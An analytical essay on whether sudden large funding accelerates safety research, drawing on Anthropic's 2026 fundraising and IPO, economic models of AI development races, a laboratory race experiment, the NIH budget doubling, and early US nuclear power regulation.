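# Does Large, Rapid Funding Accelerate Safety and Security Research in Emerging Technologies?

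## The claim and how to test it

The companies, laboratories and government programs that build a new technology, here called its developers, sometimes receive very large sums of money within a few years. Governments paid for nuclear weapons, and private investors have paid for most of the work on self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that money buys capability research, which makes a technology more powerful, cheaper or more useful. People disagree about how the money affects research on the technology's dangers. One view is that such research grows with a developer's wealth, because a richer developer can better afford test facilities, specialists and delays. Another is that it falls behind, because the money brings powerful versions of the technology into use before anyone understands how they fail.

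The argument over Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, is a current example. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company raised $124 million in May 2021, with the stated aim of building AI systems that people could better understand and control. Five years later, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round, which it expected to advance its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model), expand its computing capacity and scale its products. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for a further $81.3 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing."

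One critic, Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, expects Anthropic to spend the money on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do" (quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*). Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems, and recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems on their own. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). If Sun is right, the money will make the most dangerous systems arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve the safety problems that must be solved before then.

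METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gave this worry some support in November 2026. According to NPR's summary, METR judged that Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, mostly because the company's researchers now work with its own AI tools. This is evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup was due to investors' money.

Amodei accepts that time is valuable. In a September essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether new money leaves less time for this work, and whether what it buys is worth the lost time.

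### Three flows of money

People who argue about "funding" often have different payments in mind. Developer capital is money that investors, lenders or governments provide to an organization to build the technology, and its managers decide how to divide it. A set-aside is part of a budget that the recipient may spend only on a named purpose, such as safety research. Outside money pays researchers who do not work for a developer, whether at universities, nonprofit institutes or government laboratories. It can come from a philanthropist, a public agency or a developer.

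Anthropic's $65 billion was developer capital. The announcement listed safety research first among its uses but gave no amount for it, so it created no set-aside. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's firm obligations at about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some of that compute will presumably serve safety researchers, but a contract for chips does not reserve any for them.

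The headline sum of a share sale overstates what a developer receives when existing shareholders sell some of the shares. They did so in Anthropic's November sale, and the company was due to receive about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Developer capital can later become outside funding when people who grew rich on the shares donate some of them. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Anthropic's founders have voluntarily pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. At the offering price, 5% of the company would be worth around $55 billion, far more than Anthropic's $5 million grant program for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. But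 the pledges, as WPXI describes them, are not limited to AI safety and could also fund causes such as malaria nets. Donations may also arrive too late, since work that a laboratory does with money received in 2029 cannot affect the release of a system in 2027.

### Safety, security and risk research

Safety research is work meant to find, understand or prevent harm from accidents or unintended behavior. Security research is work meant to prevent theft, sabotage, attack or deliberate misuse. Risk research estimates how likely and severe harms are, whether or not it helps prevent them. At a nuclear plant, testing whether emergency water reaches the fuel after a pipe breaks is safety research. Studying how to keep saboteurs away from the pumps is security research, and estimating how often pipes break and how many people a radioactive release would injure is risk research.

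One product can need several of these. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The tests were risk research because they showed what an attacker could do with the model. In June the company opened a related model, Fable 5, to general use with safeguards against the most dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses. Designing those safeguards was security research.

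All these definitions classify research by its purpose, which lets developers count ambiguous work as safety research. Interpretability research, for example, may expose a hidden fault in a model and may also show engineers how to make the model more capable. A developer that reclassifies such work as safety research raises its reported safety spending without doing anything new. Any comparison over time therefore needs to apply the same rule to borderline projects every year.

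### Four links between money and safer designs

Funding can make a technology safer through research only if the money reaches safety work, people and tools exist to use it, the work yields findings, and the findings change designs before the technology is in wide use. If each of these four conditions held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about one case in four.

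Money raised may not reach safety work because nobody has spent it yet, so fundraising totals are a poor guide to research in the same year. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That balance also includes customers' payments, so it does not show exactly what happened to investors' money.

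A research field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can turn into good work in a given time. This depends on whether the field has the people and tools to do the work. A field with 50 trained specialists and one test facility does not double its output when its budget doubles. Training more specialists or building a large test facility takes years. Meanwhile, the extra money goes unspent, raises the salaries of the same 50 people, or pays for weaker projects. A sudden inflow strains absorptive capacity more than a slow one of the same size, so the question includes the speed of funding as well as the amount.

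Good people with good tools may still find nothing useful. When they do find something, somebody with authority over the design has to act on it, which usually means spending money or accepting delay. Anthropic has sometimes accepted delay. It held back Mythos, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that it also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Stavros Gadinis, of UC Berkeley's law school, told NPR that the Mythos delay came "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects investors in the newly public company to exert pressure when a safety decision lowers the share price. Together, these remarks suggest that a sound finding might change nothing if the company's lead is narrow and its shareholders are impatient, though neither is evidence that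 Anthropic will act differently now.

### Amount, share and timing

Suppose a developer's yearly research budget grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share spent on safety research falls from 10 to 4 percent. Suppose also that the design has one dangerous flaw, which takes 80 units of safety research to find and fix, and that the design reaches wide use after 1,440 units of other research.

| | Before the new money | After | Change |
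|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget per year | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Safety share | 10% | 4% | down 6 points |
| Safety research per year | 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| Other research per year | 90 | 960 | 10.7 times |
| Years until the fix | 8 | 2 | 6 years sooner |
| Years until wide use | 16 | 1.5 | 14.5 years sooner |

The funding helped if we measure the amount of safety research, which quadrupled and produced the fix six years sooner. It did not help if we measure safety research's share of the total, because the developer now does 24 units of other research for each unit of safety research, up from 9. If we measure whether the fix arrives before wide use, the result depends on the flaw. With the numbers above, the fix arrives eight years before wide use without the funding and six months after wide use with it, so the users of the richer developer's product are worse off. If the flaw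 had needed only 30 units of work, the fix would have taken three years without the funding and nine months with it. Both are early enough, so the funding would have made no difference to anyone's safety on this flaw.

In this example, the fix arrives on time whenever safety research gets at least 80 of every 1,520 units, or about 5.3 percent, whatever the size of the budget. This assumes that twice the money does the same work in half the time, which isn't true when the field has limited absorptive capacity. If the field can make good use of only 20 of its 40 units a year, the fix takes four years, and a safety share that seems adequate under that assumption is too low, or no share is high enough.

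The example also leaves out competitors, and including them makes the case for the well-funded developer stronger than the table suggests. Suppose a rival will bring a similar product into wide use in four years regardless of what this developer does, and would adopt the fix if one existed. Without new money, the fix comes in year eight, four years too late for the rival's customers. With new money, it comes in year two, and the developer can wait for it by holding its own product back only six months, still reaching the market two years before the rival. Amodei makes this kind of argument for his company. In the September essay he wrote that declining to build the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." In a television interview reported by WPXI, he compared the company's policy to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200, and using the surplus for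 "building the model in the right way."

The answer then depends on the six months. Amodei promised at the share sale to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. But thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that its business plan depends on reaching recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, described the competition as a "race dynamic in the fog of war." If he is right, even a developer that means to wait does not know whether its lead is two years or two weeks. The rival's date is also not fixed, since one company's fundraising may push others to hurry.

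### Accidents, laws and liability

Even if safety research grows after a surge of funding, the funding may have had little to do with it. New technologies can produce large externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those whose decisions cause them. Suppose a safety study costs 5 and would prevent expected losses of 20, of which 4 would fall on the developer and 16 on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will not pay 5 to save 4, however much capital it has. Capital matters for a developer that already wanted the study but could not afford it.

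Even without new funding, a law can require the study, and an accident or liability can make it worth buying. After an accident, managers may conclude that the danger is twice as likely as they had thought, which raises the developer's own expected loss from 4 to 8. Liability that makes the developer pay half of the strangers' losses raises it from 4 to 12.

Anthropic now faces several such pressures at once. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus from October, says that the company's legal form obliges it to balance stockholders' interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct," which in the example means giving some weight to the 16. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned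 and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, and Amodei wrote his essay in response to him. If the company does more safety research in 2027, the share sale will be one of at least four possible explanations.

Choosing among such explanations in a historical case requires knowing how much money came and how fast, how much of it reached safety or security research, what that research found and when, and what else happened in between. Much of the evidence is in the order of events. Money is the more likely cause if safety research rose with the budget, years before any accident, lawsuit or statute, whereas research that stayed flat through the boom and jumped the year after a disaster was more likely a response to the disaster. Comparing developers that faced the same law with very different budgets would be a better test, but pairs that are otherwise similar are rare.

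Funding can also lead to the accidents that prompt safety research, so the two causes are not fully separate. A rich developer puts more reactors, aircraft or AI models into use, and does so sooner. Some of them fail in public, and a burst of research follows. In such a case, funding accelerated safety research through the accident. This supports the claim on the amount of research but counts against it on timing, because the research came after the accident.

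## What economics says about sudden money and safety

A developer with no rivals can compare the cost of a safety study with the losses it would prevent, but a developer in a race must also consider that spending on safety may let a rival get ahead. Economists have built several models of this choice. Most of the recent ones are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The models are useful here because they let us give every developer ten times the money and change nothing else, which no historical case allows.

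### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is very valuable. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. A firm that invests in safety therefore bears all of the resulting delay itself but shares the benefit with its rivals.

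When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources also always brings the expected arrival forward, but its effect on the probability of doom given that AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is below or above a cutoff. The cutoff is the number of firms beyond which reaching AGI has a negative rather than positive expected value for them, although they still race.

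Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that the effect of resources on conditional risk changes sign at this cutoff. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, explains that with fewer players, extra resources may improve safety because firms can afford more of it alongside their capability research. The change of sign then implies that extra resources raise the risk when there are many players.

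According to Dziuda, a firm may race even when it expects to end up worse off, because "other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit the firm just as hard if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

A small game with invented numbers has the same pattern. The first firm to reach AGI wins 100 unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm loses 100. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the probability that its AGI causes a disaster equals the share it spends on speed. A firm that spent everything on speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI, or 2 years with ten times the resources. Firms discount future gains and losses at 5 percent a year. The table gives the equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing only its own share, before and after every firm's resources grow tenfold.

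| Number of firms | Expected value to each firm when AGI arrives | Risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +14, then +18 | 23.9%, then 21.4% | 42 years, then 4.7 |
| 3 | 0, then 0 | 25.0%, then 25.0% | 27 years, then 2.7 |
| 5 | −12, then −14 | 26.7%, then 28.2% | 15 years, then 1.4 |

The cutoff here is three firms. With two, AGI is good on average, so each firm wants to hurry both to beat its rival and to enjoy the gains sooner. After the new money comes, AGI is less than five years away anyway, so hurrying to enjoy the gains sooner is worth little, and the firms move some resources to safety. With five firms, AGI is bad on average, and the wish to postpone it holds each firm back a little. Once all five are rich, AGI will come within about a year and a half whatever any one firm does. Each firm can then do little to postpone it, so they spend a larger share of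 their resources on speed.

The risk changes by only a few percentage points in either direction, while the wait falls by about nine-tenths. With two firms, yearly safety spending rises slightly more than tenfold but reduces risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because risk in the game depends on the share of spending that goes to safety. If the absolute amount mattered, as it does for a flaw that takes a fixed amount of work to find, the money would reduce risk more. But the game leaves out researchers elsewhere, who would have had 42 years to work on the problem and now have less than five.

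A funding boom can also create competitors. If the money turns two poor firms into five rich ones, the risk in the game rises from 23.9 to 28.2 percent and the average wait falls from 42 years to 1.4. Investing another billion in an existing laboratory may therefore have a different effect from investing it in a new one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the remaining ones so that they have "room to pursue both safety and new capability."

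More firms don't mean more danger in every such model. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further players make the race less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. So the effect of new entrants depends on details of the contest that nobody has measured for AI. There is more agreement that rivalry can lead firms into a race they would rather avoid. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches that conclusion with a different method, treating development as an investment that firms can make now or later. It also finds that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment.

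According to an older argument, richer developers have an advantage in safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which talent, money and other resources determine how fast a firm could go without precautions, and each firm gives up some of that speed for safety. When firms can reach higher capabilities, a given level of safety is likely to take a smaller proportion of their speed. If safety takes 10 units of speed, a firm with 100 units loses a tenth and a firm with 1,000 loses a hundredth. This advantage holds if every firm must give up the same amount of speed, but it may disappear if more powerful systems need more safety work.

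### Faster safety research may not stop a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether competing firms would slow down enough to benefit from safety research if the money reached it and the research succeeded. In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the likelihood does not fall as the firm gets further above the threshold. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

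The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Suppose advancing together at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety moves at half the maximum speed. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both firms do better racing if the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant 3 percent a year, but both would be better off pacing together if it is 8 percent.

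The firms may still race. When they are equally advanced, a firm that pauses alone loses profit to its rival and doesn't keep the frontier below the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when the risk is high, and both are possible in between. In that middle range, what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

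Faster safety research reduces the growth lost to pacing. In the example, pacing would lower growth by 1 point a year instead of 5 if safety moved at 90 percent of the maximum speed. But when the risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed. So a philanthropist who doubled the pace of alignment research could make it possible for two companies to slow down together, but they might still race.

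In this model, firms' spending doesn't affect the rate of safety progress, so we can't use it to determine whether investors' money would raise that rate. But the model suggests two other ways money could matter. First, firms can sustain restraint more easily when they discount the future less. A company that will run out of cash next year has to discount heavily. Ample funding might make it more patient, although investors who want quick returns would make it less so. Second, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can develop capabilities in secret, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A rich developer may be able to do more of this secret work internally.

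*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model of firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each has little trust that its rival is rational, and learns of a stop only after a delay, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Wealth would not help either firm here, because each lacks a reason to believe the other.

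### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple version of the race. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew how long the race would go on. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it, according to the rules as restated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study in which language models played the game.

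A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback. The risk grew with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that players facing a higher maximum would choose Safe more often and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum of 60 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 90 percent.

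The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

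The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with the new predictions fixed in advance. The game also differed from AI development in that a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit others too, and no player received sudden funding. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's recklessness. If they do, a developer that uses new money to hurry may make others hurry too, including those who received none.

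### Who gives up the computing power

AI safety researchers need compute as well as salaries, and the chips they use could be serving customers or training stronger models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of those two uses should lose compute to safety research. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human experts in every field. In the baseline, a laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

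Taking compute for safety research from customers temporarily reduces their service but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research instead delays every later capability. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives, but people also spend more time living with systems at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for the finished technology.

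The better source of compute, customers or capability research, depends on what customers gain when the takeoff period ends and capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. If customers can use all of that compute, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying the end of takeoff then hurts them a lot, so they are better off giving up some service now. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and a delay hurts them little. In the baseline, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5 percent after takeoff, below which capability research should give up compute too.

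The baseline may be wrong about how laboratories divide their compute. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. When research takes up that much compute, cutting it causes less delay per unit of compute, so capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip it frees.

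In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service and the laboratory uses the freed compute for safety early in the period. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the results follow from them, so none of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 percent is a lower alternative.

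Gan's equations also imply that if a laboratory's compute suddenly doubles and all the shares stay the same, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 14.4. In the baseline, safety knowledge builds up each month at a rate that depends on the safety share, not on the amount of compute. The extra money therefore leaves the laboratory with about a fifth less safety knowledge at the end of the period, even though its safety researchers have twice as many chips.

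That conclusion rests on a debatable assumption. Some safety work probably does depend on calendar time, such as watching how a system behaves over a year of use. Other work, such as running ten thousand tests on a new model, should go faster with more chips. If most safety research is of the second kind, Gan's equations understate what money can do.

A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds competitors. In its model, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but could otherwise race, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. Under the common rule, it would be 4.1 percent.

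The large gap partly reflects how Gan models safety research. Half of what researchers learn at the baseline needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Gan has no data to support these returns, and if they were higher, a set-aside would look better compared with a slower race. Still, the comparison is a useful warning against expecting a large safety budget to make up for any amount of speed.

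### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Growth theory, which studies how societies become richer over decades, offers a more hopeful view. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones considers a society that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, an extra car or holiday adds less to their wellbeing, while an extra year to enjoy what they already have is worth more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the society moves its researchers toward saving lives.

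Suppose a year of life gives a person 5 − 1/c units of wellbeing, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. The person now has 4 units and would give up about 4 percent of consumption to remove a 1 percent risk of losing the year. If consumption doubles, wellbeing rises only to 4.5, because the year already had most of its value. But the person would now give up about 8 percent of consumption to remove the same risk, which is more than four times as much in absolute terms.

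Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to existential risk in 2020, using a model in which scientists work on either consumption or safety technology. Gan notes that in both Aschenbrenner's model and Jones's, society shifts resources toward safety as it grows richer if extra consumption loses value fast enough. In the 2026 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. A society that faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year until it develops better protection has a 63 percent chance of catastrophe if that takes a century, and about 40 percent if it takes fifty years.

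This is a serious argument against assuming that speed is always bad. It is strongest for dangers that accumulate with time, such as a stockpile of weapons that somebody might use in any given year. Other dangers come from each new step, such as training a model whose properties nobody knows, and going faster doesn't reduce the number of steps. If protection comes from research that needs calendar time, going faster also leaves less time for that research before each step. Gan's model contains both kinds of danger in equal parts, and in its baseline the loss of research time outweighs the shorter exposure.

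The argument is also hard to apply to a developer that has just raised money. In the example, the person who grows richer also bears the risk and decides what to do about it. In a company, managers decide on behalf of investors, and much of the risk falls on strangers. A person might care less about extra money as they grow richer, but there is little reason to think a company cares less about its next billion dollars of revenue because it already has ten. Growth theory gives more reason to expect a rich country's voters to demand safety, through laws or public research budgets, than to expect a rich company to supply it unprompted. Voters' demands may also take decades to grow, much longer than the weeks it takes to close a funding round.

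### How fast money becomes research

In all of these models, a developer can turn resources into safety work at once. In practice, a field's absorptive capacity limits how much of the money becomes research, and some of it only raises salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used American survey data to find that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. A good part of each spending increase paid the same people more for the same hours. He concluded that conventional estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

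Higher wages also affect employers who received none of the money. A company that hires physicists must match what the government's contractors now pay, so the same budget employs fewer of them. This is a form of crowding out, in which one party's spending reduces what others do. Capability research can crowd out safety research when both need the same people, as AI companies and independent safety institutes do. If salaries in the field double, a safety institute with a fixed budget of $2 million that employed ten people at $200,000 each can afford only five.

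Wages are less of an obstacle over a longer period, because high pay draws students into the field. But a budget can fall before those students finish their training. The best-known case is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Congress doubled its budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27.1 billion in 2003, or roughly 15 percent a year, with some of the later money going to biodefense. Growth then slowed abruptly, and within a few years the budget was falling when adjusted for inflation.

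Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the doubling of the NIH budget after 1998 in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). Universities responded to the increase by hiring researchers and building laboratories. The new researchers needed grants of their own, so applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. About 30 percent of applications for research project grants succeeded during the doubling, but only about 20 percent did by 2006, even though the budget was still twice its 1998 size in nominal dollars.

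Young researchers had particular difficulty. The average age at which a scientist won a first major NIH grant rose from the middle to late thirties in 1980 to about 42 by the mid-2000s. Most of that rise came before the doubling or had other causes, but the doubling did not reverse it. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended directing more of any future increase to early-career researchers, since a grant also trains the researcher who receives it.

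Much of the squeeze arises because grants usually last several years, so most of each year's budget is already committed to earlier winners. Suppose every grant costs 1 unit a year for four years, and an agency with a steady budget of 100 awards 25 new grants a year. If the budget then grows by 15 percent a year for five years, the agency can make 40 new awards in the first year of growth and 66 in the fifth. In the sixth year the budget stays at about 201, but earlier grants take up 159 of it, leaving room for only 42 new awards. That is a fall of 36 percent in one year, just as the people hired during the boom apply for their own grants. If the agency had instead doubled its budget evenly over twenty years, new awards would have fallen by about 5 percent when growth stopped.

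## Nuclear power in the United States, 1954 to 1979

Most of the money in nuclear power went to the companies that built reactors, whereas the money from Congress's doubling of the NIH budget went to researchers. American utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, most of them far larger than any then running. By 1968, federal spending on safety research for the type of reactor they were ordering had fallen by about a quarter. The drop had several causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research grows automatically with an industry.

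### How the government drew in private money

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private companies to build and own reactors. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that produced the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC subsidized demonstration reactors until the early 1960s and continued to enrich uranium and fund research after that. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that in 1963 one observer mocked how closely the industry identified with the AEC.

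The two responsibilities soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure it could run there safely. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner, Harold Vance, said waiting "might delay a very important program," according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor regulation. In October 1966, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after metal pieces installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant. The accident did not seriously threaten the public.

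Liability was a larger obstacle to private investment. Insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Earlier that year, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurance would pay less than 1 percent of that and the government about 7 percent, so victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

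The cap therefore weakened one reason to pay for safety research, since a reactor owner's liability was no greater for a $7 billion accident than for a $560 million one. But the same law strengthened outside scrutiny. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had objected to the Detroit permit, added clauses that required public hearings on reactor applications and made the advisory committee's reports public. The Commission disliked these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance.

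The rush of orders began with a sale at a loss. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other buyers. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts before they stopped offering them in 1966, but they convinced utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. By Walker's count, utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. (The NRC's history gives 4 for 1965.)

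Manufacturers also scaled up their reactor designs without waiting to learn from smaller ones, because they expected large plants to produce cheaper electricity. When they began selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's opening in 1969, the Commission issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

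### Why size made the cooling system decisive

Nearly all of these were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the hot, pressurized water rushes out as steam and liquid. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material already in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 percent as much as before the shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt plant normally makes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would still have to remove about 210 megawatts. A 200-megawatt plant would have to remove about 42.

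Without water, the cladding heats up quickly. It can swell and narrow the channels between the tubes, which makes the fuel harder to cool. At higher temperatures, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, releasing more heat as well as hydrogen, which can explode. The reaction makes the tubes brittle, and if they shatter, the fuel may collapse into a heap that water cannot get through. An emergency core cooling system is meant to prevent this by spraying or flooding the core with water from separate tanks and pumps. It has to deliver enough water quickly, while steam is still pushing outward.

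Until the mid-1960s, regulators did not think public safety depended on this system. If it failed and the fuel melted, they expected the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material. Larger reactors made this doubtful, because they produced more heat after shutdown and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, a sequence engineers nicknamed the China syndrome.

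The advisory committee recognized the problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing two proposed plants in Illinois and New York. It drafted a letter calling for a vigorous research program that would produce better protection within two years. The commissioners feared that the letter would alarm the public and harm the industry, so they asked the committee not to send it and offered to set up a task force instead. In October 1967 the task force reported that if emergency cooling failed, nobody could be certain that containment would hold. It was fairly confident that the cooling would work, but its only evidence came from small laboratory experiments.

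Risk research found the danger about two years before the first of the larger plants opened. That was early enough to change equipment, and manufacturers added cooling capacity. But utilities had already ordered dozens of large reactors, so if research had shown that reactors needed to be smaller or built at remote sites, making those changes would have been very expensive.

### The safety budget during the boom

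The Commission spent the following amounts on reactor safety research, according to Walker.

| Fiscal year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | All reactor safety research | $24 million |
| 1966 | All reactor safety research (estimate) | $35.4 million |
| 1968 to 1971 | Light-water reactors | About $23 million a year |
| 1969 | Breeder reactors | $5.2 million |
| 1970 | Breeder reactors | $7 million |

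The Commission's budget for light-water safety research grew before most of the reactor orders came and shrank afterwards. It fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to $23 million, a cut of around 40 percent after inflation, since consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 1966 and 1971. The $23 million covered a year of safety research for every light-water reactor in the country and was about a third of the cost of the Oyster Creek plant alone. General Electric and Westinghouse had lost more on their introductory offers than the Commission spent on this research from 1968 through 1971.

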